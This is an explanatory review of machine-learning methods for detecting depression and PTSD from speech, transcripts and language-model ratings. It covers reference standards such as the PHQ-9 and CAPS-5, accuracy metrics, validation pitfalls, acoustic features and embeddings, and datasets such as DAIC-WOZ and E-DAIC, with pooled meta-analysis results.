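# Detecting depression and PTSD from speech, social media, phones and wearables: accuracy, datasets and transfer to new populations

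## What are these systems meant to detect, and how is accuracy measured?

Clinicians diagnose depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) by talking to people, and no blood test or brain scan can confirm either diagnosis. For more than a decade, researchers have also tried to detect these disorders from the sound of a voice, the wording of online posts, or the sleep and movement that phones and wristbands record in the background. They use machine learning, in which a program takes in many examples, each with a label such as "depressed" or "not depressed", and adjusts its internal numbers until its output matches the labels as closely as it can. The program then predicts a label for someone new. Published accuracy is often high, but the meaning of a figure such as 80% depends heavily on where the labels came from and whom the researchers tested.

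### The two disorders

The usual definition of depression comes from the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Its criteria, as listed in UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), require at least five symptoms within the same two weeks and a change from how the person functioned before. At least one symptom must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other symptoms involve sleep, appetite, energy, concentration, guilt or worthlessness, visible restlessness or slowing, and thoughts of death. Symptoms that clearly come from another medical condition do not count.

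The list has nine symptoms, so two people can both qualify for the diagnosis with only one in common. Several symptoms can also take opposite forms, so one patient may sleep four hours and pace the room while another sleeps twelve and hardly moves. No single pattern of sleep, movement or speech corresponds to the diagnosis. WHO's *World mental health today* (2025) estimates that 332 million people of all ages had depressive disorders in 2021. The rate among people aged 20 and over was 5.7%.

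PTSD follows a traumatic event such as war, an accident or sexual violence. According to *Post-traumatic stress disorder*, a fact sheet from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), around 70% of people experience a potentially traumatic event in their lifetime and 5.6% of those develop PTSD, though the rate is 15.3% among people exposed to war or violent conflict. People with PTSD relive the event in memories, nightmares or flashbacks, avoid whatever reminds them of it, and stay on guard. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) lists the minimum for an adult diagnosis as one re-experiencing symptom, one avoidance symptom, two arousal symptoms and two symptoms of thinking and mood, all lasting at least a month. The thinking and mood symptoms overlap with those of depression, and many patients have both disorders. Patients may also avoid talking about the event with a doctor,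 which is a problem for any method that needs people to talk.

One argument for automatic detection is that many people go without care. WHO estimates that only 9% of people with major depression get minimally adequate treatment. Two-thirds of countries have no more than one psychiatrist per 200,000 people, and WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) gives a global median of 13 mental health workers of any kind per 100,000. Many people in rich countries also go without care. In the United States, Brody and Hughes (2025) found in *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* that 39.3% of those with probable depression had received counselling or therapy in the previous year. Diagnosis also depends on what people can and will say about themselves, and clinicians do not always agree on how to interpret it. In *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in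 Detecting Depression*, a pooled analysis of 105 studies, Maran, Braquehais and colleagues (2025) add that speech is cheap to record and harder to manipulate on purpose than a questionnaire answer. The point about manipulation is weakened because most of the models they reviewed learned from questionnaire answers. Flagging more people also does nothing about the shortage of clinicians to see them.

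### Questionnaires and interviews

Researchers train a model to predict a label for each person, then score it against the same kind of label, called the reference standard. In depression research, the label usually comes from a questionnaire that the person fills in. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) has nine questions, one for each DSM symptom of depression. People mark how often each problem troubled them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual cut-off for probable depression. The PHQ-8 omits the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm. The BDI-II (Beck Depression Inventory) is a longer questionnaire, with 21 items. Maran and colleagues counted 51 speech studies that used a PHQ label and 23 that used a version of the Beck inventory, compared with 10 that used a diagnosis under DSM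 criteria.

The alternative is an interview, such as the SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM), which covers mental disorders generally. An experienced diagnostician works through set questions but may rephrase them, probe, and use clinical judgement. The PTSD counterpart is the CAPS-5 (Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale), which takes 45 to 60 minutes according to the International Society for Traumatic Stress Studies page *Clinician Administered PTSD Scale (CAPS-5)*. The interviewer rates each of 20 symptoms from 0 to 4, and a symptom rated 2 or higher counts as present. According to *Validation of the PCL-5 in Dutch trauma-exposed adults*, a diagnosis then requires the same pattern of symptoms that NIMH lists, plus significant distress or impairment. The PCL-5, a self-report form, covers the same 20 symptoms in far less time.

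Depression questionnaires flag many more people than diagnostic interviews do. In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) pooled the individual records of 9,242 people from 44 studies in which everyone had both the PHQ-9 and the SCID, a diagnostic interview. On the PHQ-9, 24.6% scored 10 or more, while interviewers diagnosed major depression in 12.1%. Part of the reason is that no questionnaire covers everything an interviewer checks, such as whether a physical illness explains the symptoms. The cut-off is also deliberately low because it is meant for screening, which aims to find possible cases for further assessment. Raising the cut-off to 14 gave the closest match to the SCID on average, but the PHQ-9 estimate of prevalence in any one new study could still be about 14 percentage points too low or too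 high.

Questionnaires and interviews also often identify different people as depressed. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* compares the two methods in a survey of 4,483 German adults. A stricter PHQ-9 rule that counts symptoms classified 2.7% of them as depressed, and a fully scripted interview classified 3.9%. But only 38% of the people the interview classified as depressed were also depressed according to the questionnaire.

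A model trained to predict questionnaire results is limited by the questionnaire's own accuracy. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* summarises a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people in which the PHQ-9, at a cut-off of 10, identified 88% of those found to have depression in a semi-structured interview like the SCID and correctly ruled it out in 86% of the rest. Against fully scripted interviews, it identified only 67% to 75% of those with depression. A speech model that reproduced PHQ-9 results perfectly would score 100% when tested against the PHQ-9, but would make the same mistakes in detecting depression.

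### Four tasks under one name

"Detecting depression" can mean four different jobs, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

Much of the published work compares people who are clearly depressed with healthy volunteers, often in groups of nearly equal size. In the speech studies that Maran and colleagues reviewed, an average of 45.9% of participants were depressed, about eight times the proportion among adults worldwide. These designs also tend to leave out the people who are hardest to classify, such as someone who is grieving or someone whose chronic pain disrupts their sleep. They are a sensible way to test whether any signal exists.

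Screening a general population is harder because the aim is to find unrecognised cases, most of the people tested are well, and the sample includes all the people who are hard to classify. The unrecognised cases also tend to be milder, since people with more severe illness are often already in treatment.

Some systems estimate severity instead of giving a yes-or-no answer, typically by predicting a PHQ or BDI-II total. Researchers then report the average gap between predicted and actual scores. The conventional PHQ-9 thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms are 5, 10, 15 and 20, so an average error of five points amounts to a whole severity band. Maran and colleagues left severity studies out of their analysis, so their pooled figures don't cover this task.

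Tracking follows one person over time, often someone already diagnosed, and compares them with their own past to catch a relapse or see whether treatment works. A model may rank a hundred strangers quite well because some of them have slept badly for years, yet miss the month in which one of them gets worse. A model may also detect changes in one person but rank different people poorly. Morgado (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, treats diagnosis and monitoring as separate domains with separate evidence, and notes that studies of passive sensing (collecting data such as location or sleep without asking the person to do anything) rarely follow people for more than 12 weeks, which leaves little time for anyone to relapse.

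### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a model screens 100 people, 13 of whom are ill, meaning that they score 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. That proportion is realistic, since Brody and Hughes found that 13.1% of Americans aged 12 and over scored this high between August 2021 and August 2023. An interviewer would probably confirm fewer cases. The hypothetical model in the table correctly flags 10 of the 13 ill people and wrongly flags 17 of the 87 well ones. The table compares it with a rule that calls everyone well.

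| | Invented model | Call everyone well |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged (of 13) | 10 | 0 |
| Well people cleared (of 87) | 70 | 87 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |
| Sensitivity | 77% | 0% |
| Specificity | 80% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.57 | 0 |
| F1, ill class | 0.50 | 0 |
| F1, well class | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 people whom the test classifies correctly. The empty rule wins on it, 87 to 80, without finding a single ill person. Sensitivity (the share of ill people flagged) and specificity (the share of well people cleared) show why, because accuracy is just a weighted average of the two:

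accuracy = 0.13 × sensitivity + 0.87 × specificity

The weights are the shares of ill and well people in the sample, so accuracy here depends almost entirely on the results for well people. In a study where 46% of participants are depressed, calling everyone well scores only 54%, so 80% accuracy would be a good result. In a sample where fewer than 20% are depressed, 80% accuracy would be worse than calling everyone well.

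Youden's J is the unweighted sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus 1. It is zero for any rule that doesn't use information about the person being assessed. For example, flagging a random 20% of people catches on average 20% of the ill and clears 80% of the well, so J is 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.

The F1 score combines sensitivity with precision, also called positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are ill (10 of 27 here). Precision falls as the illness becomes rarer. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same number plus all the errors: 20 / (20 + 17 + 3) = 0.50. Calculated for the people who are well, F1 is 140 / 160 = 0.88, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.69. Unlike J, macro-F1 has no fixed score for a model that cannot detect illness. In this sample, labelling everyone as well would give a macro-F1 of 0.47, so a score near 0.5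 does not mean that a model is half right.

Accuracy can also mislead in real data. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* covered 676 patients at South African clinics, about 11% of whom had major depression by the SCID. At its highest cut-off, the two-question PHQ-2 caught none of them but still classified 88.6% of patients correctly. On the PHQ-9, raising the cut-off from 5 to 10 increased accuracy from 72.8% to 90.2%. But sensitivity fell from 80.5% to 41.6%, against a pooled figure of 88%, and J fell from 0.52 to 0.38. Choosing the cut-off by accuracy would therefore have missed most of the depressed patients.

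Most models produce a score, as the PHQ-9 does, and somebody has to pick the cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms as the cut-off moves) avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. With 13 ill and 87 well people there are 1,131 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.85 means that about 961 of them are in the right order. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. However, a clinic must use one cut-off, and the AUC does not measure how many ill people the model misses there. Morgado adds that it gives little information about calibration, meaning whether three in ten of the people given a 30% risk turn out to be ill.

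### Testing on people the model has not met

A model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise its examples, so researchers divide their data. They train the model on a training set, compare versions and choose settings on a validation set, and keep a test set for one final measurement. People also use "validation" to mean the whole process of checking a model. Setting aside a fixed portion of the data is called the hold-out method, which Maran and colleagues found in 64 of their 105 studies.

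When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. In k-fold cross-validation, which 38 studies used, researchers split the data into, for example, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. Leave-one-out cross-validation, used in 18 studies, holds back a single case each time. Both methods overstate accuracy if researchers try many versions of a model and report the one that did best on the test parts, because its lead is partly luck. Nested cross-validation, which two of the 105 studies used, guards against this by choosing the settings in a second rotation inside each training portion. The data must also be split by person, not by recording. Otherwise the same speaker can appear in both the training and test data, an error known as speaker leakage.

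Small samples make all of these estimates imprecise. Morgado reports a median of about 60 participants in passive-sensing studies. Holding out a fifth of them for testing gives a test set of 12 people, and if half of those are ill, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by 17 percentage points. Cross-validation reduces the problem by testing everyone in turn, but the estimate still depends on only 60 people.

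The checks described so far are all internal validation, in which the people in the test are new to the model but come from the same dataset as those it learned from. They answered the same advertisement or attended the same clinic, usually speak the same language, and were recorded with the same equipment. External validation tests the finished model on people from a different dataset, site or population. Only this check comes close to real use, and it is rare. Morgado reports typical internal AUCs of 0.80 to 0.88 in psychiatric AI, and finds external validation in only 2% of passive-sensing studies.

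## How does a model turn speech into a depression score?

Psychiatrists listened for depression in patients' voices long before anyone could measure its effects on speech. Clinicians have described depressed speech as "monotone", "lifeless" and "metallic" (Marmar, Brown and colleagues, 2019, *Speech-Based Markers for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in U.S. Veterans*). Measurements mostly support these descriptions. Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout (2026), in *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health*, reviewed 68 studies, 56 of them on depression, and found that depressed people usually spoke more slowly and quietly, paused more, varied their pitch less and said less overall, though some studies found otherwise.

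Depression is usually thought to affect speech through psychomotor retardation, a slowing of movement and thought that is one of the DSM symptoms of depression. Speaking takes fast, fine coordination of the breath, larynx, tongue and lips, so a general slowing ought to be audible. Menne, Dörr and colleagues (2026), in *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression*, add that low arousal and poorer control of the muscles of the larynx may make the vocal folds vibrate less regularly. But the DSM symptom also covers agitation, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaCalib*, point out that an agitated patient may sound tense or hurried. Long pauses also have ordinary causes, such as planning a sentence or waiting for the other person to speak. Because no single measurement is enough for a diagnosis, models combine dozens or even thousands of them.

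### From recording to score

The veterans' study is a good one to follow step by step because Marmar and colleagues describe their method in unusual detail. They were looking for PTSD and excluded anyone with current major depression, but depression models that use measured features work in much the same way. They used recordings of diagnostic interviews with 129 men who had served in Iraq or Afghanistan.

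The first step is to isolate the patient's voice. The interviewer and patient each had a microphone, but each microphone also picked up the other person. A voice-activity detector, which estimates whether a moment of sound contains speech, scored both channels, and the researchers kept only the stretches where the patient's channel scored higher. They also removed noisy recordings by hand and dropped very short answers such as "yes". This left an average of 35 minutes of clean speech per person, in separate stretches that the paper calls "spurts".

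Software then slid a window of 5 to 25 milliseconds along each spurt. Each position of the window is called a frame. A frame is so short that the mouth hardly moves and the vocal folds vibrate at a nearly constant rate, so the program can treat the sound as steady and measure its pitch, loudness and many other properties.

This produces thousands of measurements a minute, so people who talk longer have more of them, but a classifier needs the same number of inputs for everyone. The researchers therefore summarised each spurt with statistics such as the average, the spread, and the time between a measurement's lowest and highest values. They then calculated statistics of those statistics across all of a person's spurts. For example, one of the final features was based on estimates of how long the tongue took to travel from one extreme to the other. The program averaged these within each spurt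 and kept the value for the slowest spurt.

Repeating the procedure for every measurement gave 40,526 numbers per person, more than 300 times the number of veterans in the study. With that many numbers, some will separate ill veterans from healthy ones by chance.

The researchers classified people with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the participants and sorts people through a series of splits, such as whether a feature is above or below some value. A person's score is the share of PTSD cases among the training participants who ended up in the same branch, averaged over the trees that had not trained on that person. The researchers started with the best 500 features, discarded the least useful one at a time, and settled on 18. They used the same 129 men to pick those features and to score the forest, so its very high accuracy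 is probably overestimated, and they called for a test on an independent sample.

The forest's output is a probability, so it needs a cut-off like any other score. Marmar and colleagues reported their results at 0.423.

### What the features measure

To make vowels and other voiced sounds, the vocal folds open and close many times a second, and the throat and mouth then shape the sound. Most acoustic features describe one of these two stages. The table's descriptions follow Menne and colleagues, and its findings come from the review by Uy and colleagues.

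| Feature | What it measures | Usual finding in depression |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate | Lower, or less varied |
| Loudness | Volume of the speech | Quieter |
| Pauses | Number and length of silences | Longer or more frequent |
| Jitter | Tiny differences in length between one vibration and the next, heard as an unsteady voice | Variable, often higher |
| Shimmer | Tiny differences in strength between vibrations, heard as a crackly or hoarse voice | Variable, often higher |
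| Formants | Resonances of the throat and mouth, which differ between clear and mumbled vowels | Variable |
| MFCCs | How sound energy spreads across low and high frequencies | No consistent direction |

To compute MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), the software measures each frame's energy in a series of frequency bands spaced roughly as the human ear spaces them, then compresses that profile into a short list of numbers. According to *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)* (Eyben, Scherer and colleagues, 2016), the first few numbers reflect the overall balance of low and high frequencies, while the later ones hold finer detail that probably has more to do with which speech sound the person is making. Of the 68 reviewed studies, 37 used MFCCs, which often predict well within a dataset. But a clinician can't hear a drop in the third coefficient, so it is harder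 to check than a claim that a patient pauses more than last month.

Even a simple measure like pause length depends on how a study defines a pause. Menne and colleagues counted any silence of at least 100 milliseconds found by their voice-activity detector as a pause. Eyben and colleagues' feature set approximates pauses as stretches of any length in which the vocal folds are not vibrating, so the "s" in "yes" can count towards them. Two studies that both report longer pauses may therefore have measured different things.

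That feature set, eGeMAPS (the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set), was an attempt to standardize the features that laboratories compute. It starts with 18 frame-level measurements, including pitch, loudness, jitter, shimmer and formants, and takes the average and relative spread of each. It adds more statistics for pitch and loudness, such as percentiles and the steepness of rises and falls. A few more averages and six timing measures bring the basic set to 62 numbers. The extended set adds the first four MFCCs and some other measures for a total of 88, all of which free software can compute.

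The designers kept the set small because collections of several thousand features tend to fit the quirks of one dataset and do worse on another. They tested it on emotional speech, not on depression. Averaged over five datasets, a classifier using the 88 features told high-energy from low-energy emotion correctly about 80% of the time, slightly better than one using 6,373 features. It told positive from negative emotion correctly only 66% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. These features capture how much energy is in a voice better than whether the speaker feels good or bad, and a person can sound flat from tiredness as well as depression.

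### Speech embeddings

Many researchers now start from a network pretrained on speech, such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM or XLS-R (a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0), instead of choosing features by hand. During pretraining, the network learns to predict hidden stretches of audio from the surrounding sound. The audio needs no labels, so researchers can use huge amounts of it. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (2026) reports that WavLM was pretrained on 94,000 hours of English. DAIC-WOZ, a widely used English depression corpus, has 189 interviews of 5 to 20 minutes each, or at most 63 hours in all.

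The network passes each frame through a stack of layers. The smaller version of WavLM has 12 layers that each produce 768 numbers per frame, and the larger has 24 that each produce 1,024. Averaging a layer's output over all frames gives one list of numbers for the whole stretch of audio, called a speech embedding.

Researchers must also choose which of the model's layers to use. Early layers generally represent the sound itself, while later ones represent more of the words and meaning. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) cites evidence that middle layers often capture intonation and emotion best. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (2025) notes that results in earlier comparisons varied considerably with the layer. The layer is therefore one more setting to tune on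 a small dataset.

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, tried the common ways of using such a network. The simplest version averaged wav2vec 2.0's last layer and fed the result to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. Another joined an XLS-R embedding to the 88 eGeMAPS features, and a third learned how much weight to give each layer. They trained each version both with the pretrained network frozen, so that only the small parts added on top changed, and with fine-tuning, which also adjusted the network's upper layers. Fine-tuning lets the network adapt to depression, but it also means adjusting millions of numbers using data from only a couple of hundred people.

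An embedding keeps almost everything in the audio, including who is speaking and much of what the person says, so a good result from one doesn't establish that depression is audible in the manner of speaking. In *DepFlow*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the manner of speaking. They compressed WavLM's output to 32 numbers and trained two extra classifiers to recover the speaker's identity and the speech sounds from those numbers. They trained the embedding to predict depression while making both of these classifiers fail. The resulting embedding separated depressed from non-depressed speakers with an AUC of 0.69, a real but modest signal. Some trace of the words may have survived, since the procedure removes only what the two classifiers could detect.

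### Transcripts

The opposite approach uses the words instead of the voice. A speech recogniser such as Whisper transcribes the recording, and a diarisation program marks who spoke when. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) then converted each of the participant's turns into a text embedding, a list of 1,792 numbers that represents meaning, as the speech embedding represents sound. They added the length of the turn and the gap before it, which restored a little of the timing that a transcript loses. A network processed the turns in order and produced one score per person.

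A transcript leaves out pitch and loudness, so "I'm fine" in a flat mumble becomes the same text as "I'm fine" with a laugh. But it gives the model direct access to what people report about their lives. In recordings of ordinary primary-care visits, *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) found that conversations with depressed patients had fewer positive words, more sadness and more words like "I" and "me". Other word patterns are less settled. Menne and colleagues cite work linking depression to impersonal pronouns and past-tense verbs, but warn that such findings vary with the task.

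In the primary-care study, a simple classifier that split each transcript into short chunks and averaged their embeddings beat a network designed for long documents. The paper's explanation is that patients mention symptoms in a few brief moments, which can be obscured by a long conversation about other things. Consistent with this, Ishikawa and Duke found that their text model's scores jumped in passages about symptoms, while their audio model's scores barely moved.

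The source of the transcript therefore matters. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) observes that speech from a clinical assessment usually comes with a clinician's rating or a questionnaire score, so a model's estimate mostly repeats what the clinician already knows. A text model would be more useful on everyday conversation, where people may never mention their symptoms.

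### Language models as raters

A large language model can estimate depression without being trained for the task. Ishikawa and Duke gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the transcript of each interview and a short instruction to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate the person's eight PHQ-8 answers, add them up, and give a probability of depression. Although the model had not trained on any of their labelled interviews, its probabilities ranked people better than the text classifier they had trained for the purpose. The best cut-off for classifying someone as depressed was about 0.15, so the obvious choice of 0.5 would have worked poorly.

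In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) scored the same 189 interviews with 880 different raters. The raters were built by combining 11 open models with five wordings of the request, two versions of the transcript (the participant's words alone or the whole conversation), and several ways of collecting and adding up the answers. The choice of model accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between the participants accounted for only 10.5%.

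Many of these raters did well on AUC, the usual measure, but they often disagreed about who should screen positive. When Lin compared random pairs of raters with AUCs of at least 0.70, the two disagreed about 40% of participants on average. A rater can rank people correctly, and so have a high AUC, while scoring everyone too high or too low. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom scored 10 or more on their own PHQ-8, the Qwen version would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral version would flag 80 and miss one.

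Changes with no clinical meaning also affected the scores. When the models answered with letters, reversing the order so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all" changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Larger models ranked people better but were no better calibrated.

Part of the problem is that an interview may not cover every symptom on the questionnaire, but the model still has to score each one. If nobody mentions appetite, for example, it must still enter a number for appetite. Telling the models to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent cut the median share flagged by 27 points. Psychiatrists who reviewed another language model's errors in *DepressLLM* (2025) noted similar problems, such as past symptoms that the model treated as current and accounts that barely mentioned distress. In several cases, they thought the model's reading of the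 interview was reasonable and the person's own PHQ-9 score was puzzling.

Local data can make raters more accurate and consistent. Lin used 40 people with known PHQ-8 scores to reset each rater's threshold, which raised accuracy from about 60% to 75% and halved the disagreement between raters. Two raters still disagreed on one person in five, because they differed in how they ranked people as well as in how severely they scored them.

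### Combining voice and words

Clinicians listen to a patient's words and voice together, and audio-language models can do the same because they accept sound as well as text. In ParaCalib, Li and colleagues had one such model describe each utterance in plain language, including its pace, pauses and energy. A second model turned the description into seven numbers: five for qualities of the voice, one for how strongly the utterance suggested depression, and one for confidence. Only the small final classifier was trained on depression labels.

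The researchers wanted a pause to count differently depending on what the person was saying, and in a test on 100 utterances it did. When they kept the description of the voice the same but changed the accompanying words, the depression score changed. This is closer to how people listen, but it also means that a score presented as a measure of vocal behaviour partly measures what the person said.

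Audio-language models probably make little use of the voice. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), which studied pain rather than depression, traced vocal cues through several such models. The cues were easiest to recover from the early layers that process sound and harder to recover from deeper layers, and the models' verbal reasoning made little use of them. Writing the cues out in words improved predictions when the models compared recordings of the same speaker.

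## What data are speech models built on, and what accuracy do they report?

Many speech models for depression were trained on the same 189 conversations with an animated character called Ellie. The recordings form a corpus (a collection of labelled recordings or texts) called the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). Of the 105 speech studies that Maran and colleagues pooled, 35 used this corpus, so published accuracy depends a good deal on who those 189 people were.

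### DAIC-WOZ

In the "Wizard of Oz" interviews, participants talked in North American English to Ellie, an on-screen character that a hidden interviewer controlled from another room. The project aimed to build a program that could interview people by itself and pick up signs of mental illness. The full corpus, introduced in *The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus of human and computer interviews* (Gratch, Artstein and colleagues, 2014), therefore also includes interviews by people and by a fully automatic Ellie.

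The operator chose Ellie's prompts from a fixed list. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) counts 191 prompts, including questions about daily life and sleep, sympathetic replies, expressions of surprise, and requests such as "could you tell me more?" In a sample transcript in *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025), Ellie asks about something the person had recently enjoyed. The fixed list makes the interviews easier to compare than a clinician's would be, but models can learn to use the prompts as a cue.

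Papers differ on how long the corpus's interviews lasted. Some give 5 to 20 minutes, while *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) gives 7 to 33.

The label is the participant's own PHQ-8 score, not a diagnosis, and 56 of the 189 people (30%) scored 10 or more. Some of the 56 probably did not have major depression, since Levis and colleagues found that about twice as many people reach this cut-off on the similar PHQ-9 as are diagnosed in an interview. Maran and colleagues note that the participants were volunteers and that the corpus has little information about other things that might affect their speech. Many were army veterans, according to Sha, Qualter and colleagues in *The Illusion of Detection*, so they don't represent the general population. About 38% of the women were labelled depressed, compared with about 22% of the men, so a model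 could gain some accuracy just by recognising a woman's voice.

Researchers usually train on 107 of the interviews, compare versions of a model on 35 and test on 47. If depression is as common in the test set as in the whole corpus, about 14 of those 47 people are depressed, so each one the model misses lowers its sensitivity by about seven percentage points.

DAIC-WOZ became popular partly because it is free to researchers and includes audio, video, transcripts and labels. Burdisso and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ: On the Validity of Using the Therapist's Prompts*, reported that it had been cited more than a thousand times and noted the lack of newer data like it.

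### The AVEC competitions and E-DAIC

Competitions made DAIC-WOZ a standard test. In the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), teams analyse the same recordings under the same rules. *AVEC 2016* (2016) describes that year's contest, which had a depression task on DAIC-WOZ. *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) presents an extended version of the corpus for the 2019 contest, E-DAIC, with 275 people and 73 hours of recordings, or about 16 minutes per person.

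Ringeval and colleagues divided E-DAIC into 163 people for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. The training and development sets include interviews in which a human operated Ellie, the virtual interviewer, and interviews in which Ellie was fully automatic. The test set includes only the automatic kind. Ringeval and colleagues worried that a human operator might steer the conversation in ways that made depression easier to detect, and that an automatic interviewer might conduct the interview badly. The test set was meant to show whether models still worked without a human operator. E-DAIC contains interviews from DAIC-WOZ, so good results on both corpora don't show that a model works on two separate groups of people.

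The task in 2019 was to predict each person's PHQ-8 total, not to sort people into depressed and well. The organisers ranked teams by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures how closely predictions *x* match true scores *y*:

CCC = 2ρσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here ρ is the ordinary correlation, the σs are standard deviations and the μs are averages. Unlike ordinary correlation, CCC penalises predictions that are too high or too low on average. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 6 and a model predicts every score exactly five points too high, which is the width of a severity band. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 72 / (72 + 25) = 0.74.

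The organisers kept the test labels secret and let each team submit only five sets of predictions, so teams couldn't try hundreds of models and report the one that scored best by chance. Ordinary papers face no such limit. Ishikawa and Duke report that most E-DAIC studies still use this single test set, usually to classify people into two groups, and they found in their own experiments that rankings on it are unstable.

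### Other speech corpora

Other public corpora are mostly smaller and differ in almost every respect. The table combines figures from *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection* (Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling, 2026), *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), and Sha and colleagues.

| Corpus | Language | People | Speech task | Reference standard | Share depressed |
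|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | 189 | Interview with Ellie | PHQ-8 | 30% |
| CMDC | Chinese | 78 | Clinical interview | MINI (a structured diagnostic interview) | 33% |
| EATD | Chinese | 162 | Answers to set questions | SDS (a self-report questionnaire) | 19% |
| ANDROIDS | Italian | 112 | Reading a passage aloud | Clinical diagnosis | 52% |
| MPDD, younger group | Chinese | 88 | Reading and a self-introduction | PHQ-9 | 11% |
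| MPDD, older group | Chinese | 87 | Interview | PHQ-9 | 13% |
| Bridge2AI-Voice | English | 833 | Speaking tasks in varied settings | PHQ-9 | 13% of those who answered it |

ANDROIDS also has recorded interviews. Bridge2AI-Voice, the largest by far, recruited patients at specialty clinics in the United States.

Two more Chinese corpora consist of clinical interviews. MODMA includes both a clinical diagnosis and PHQ-9 and BDI-II scores for each person, so researchers can test a model against both kinds of label. PDCH contains recorded consultations labelled with the HAMD-17, a depression scale that a clinician fills in. Ishikawa and Duke split the HAMD-17 scores into two groups and reported results for cut-offs of 8, 17 and 24.

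The share of depressed people in a corpus partly reflects such choices. MPDD's creators counted people with mild symptoms as depressed, and Polak and colleagues raised the threshold to make MPDD comparable with the other corpora. They pooled both MPDD groups with EATD, ANDROIDS and part of DAIC-WOZ, for a total of 590 people, 150 of them depressed.

Some collections are larger. Fisher and colleagues list one with PHQ-8 labels in which about 11,000 people answered an app's questions on topics such as work and home. But speech studies with hundreds or thousands of participants are unusual, and 56 of the 105 studies Maran and colleagues reviewed used data the researchers had collected themselves.

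### Why there is so little data

Privacy is one reason. A voice can identify its owner, and people interviewed about their mental health are likely to mention family, work and past events. Deleting names removes only some of this identifying information, and altering the voice could destroy the features a model needs. Researchers who want E-DAIC must sign the *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement*, which forbids them to publish anything that could identify a participant.

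Good labels are also slow to collect. Labelling 1,000 people with an interview as long as the CAPS-5 takes 750 to 1,000 hours of a trained interviewer's time. A questionnaire takes almost none, which helps explain why so many corpora use one.

The third obstacle is consent. Patients who agree to treatment haven't agreed to let other laboratories listen to their sessions, so researchers must ask them, and some will refuse. Those who consent to sharing may differ from those who refuse, perhaps by being less ill or less ashamed of their symptoms.

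### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis averages results from many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Maran and colleagues searched for speech studies published from 2013 to April 2025. Because many papers tried several models, they pooled the best and worst values that each paper reported. Fisher and colleagues pooled studies of language, both transcripts of speech and people's own writing. *npj Digital Medicine* published their analysis in 2026, but their figures here come from the November 2025 preprint.

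| | Speech, best values | Speech, worst values | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.60 | not pooled |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| AUC | not pooled | not pooled | 0.79 |

The pooled best values for speech give a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.67, and the worst give 0.23. Both are somewhat exaggerated because a paper's best sensitivity and best specificity may come from different models. An accuracy of 0.66 is also not far above the 0.54 that a model would get by labeling everyone as not depressed, since on average 46% of participants were depressed.

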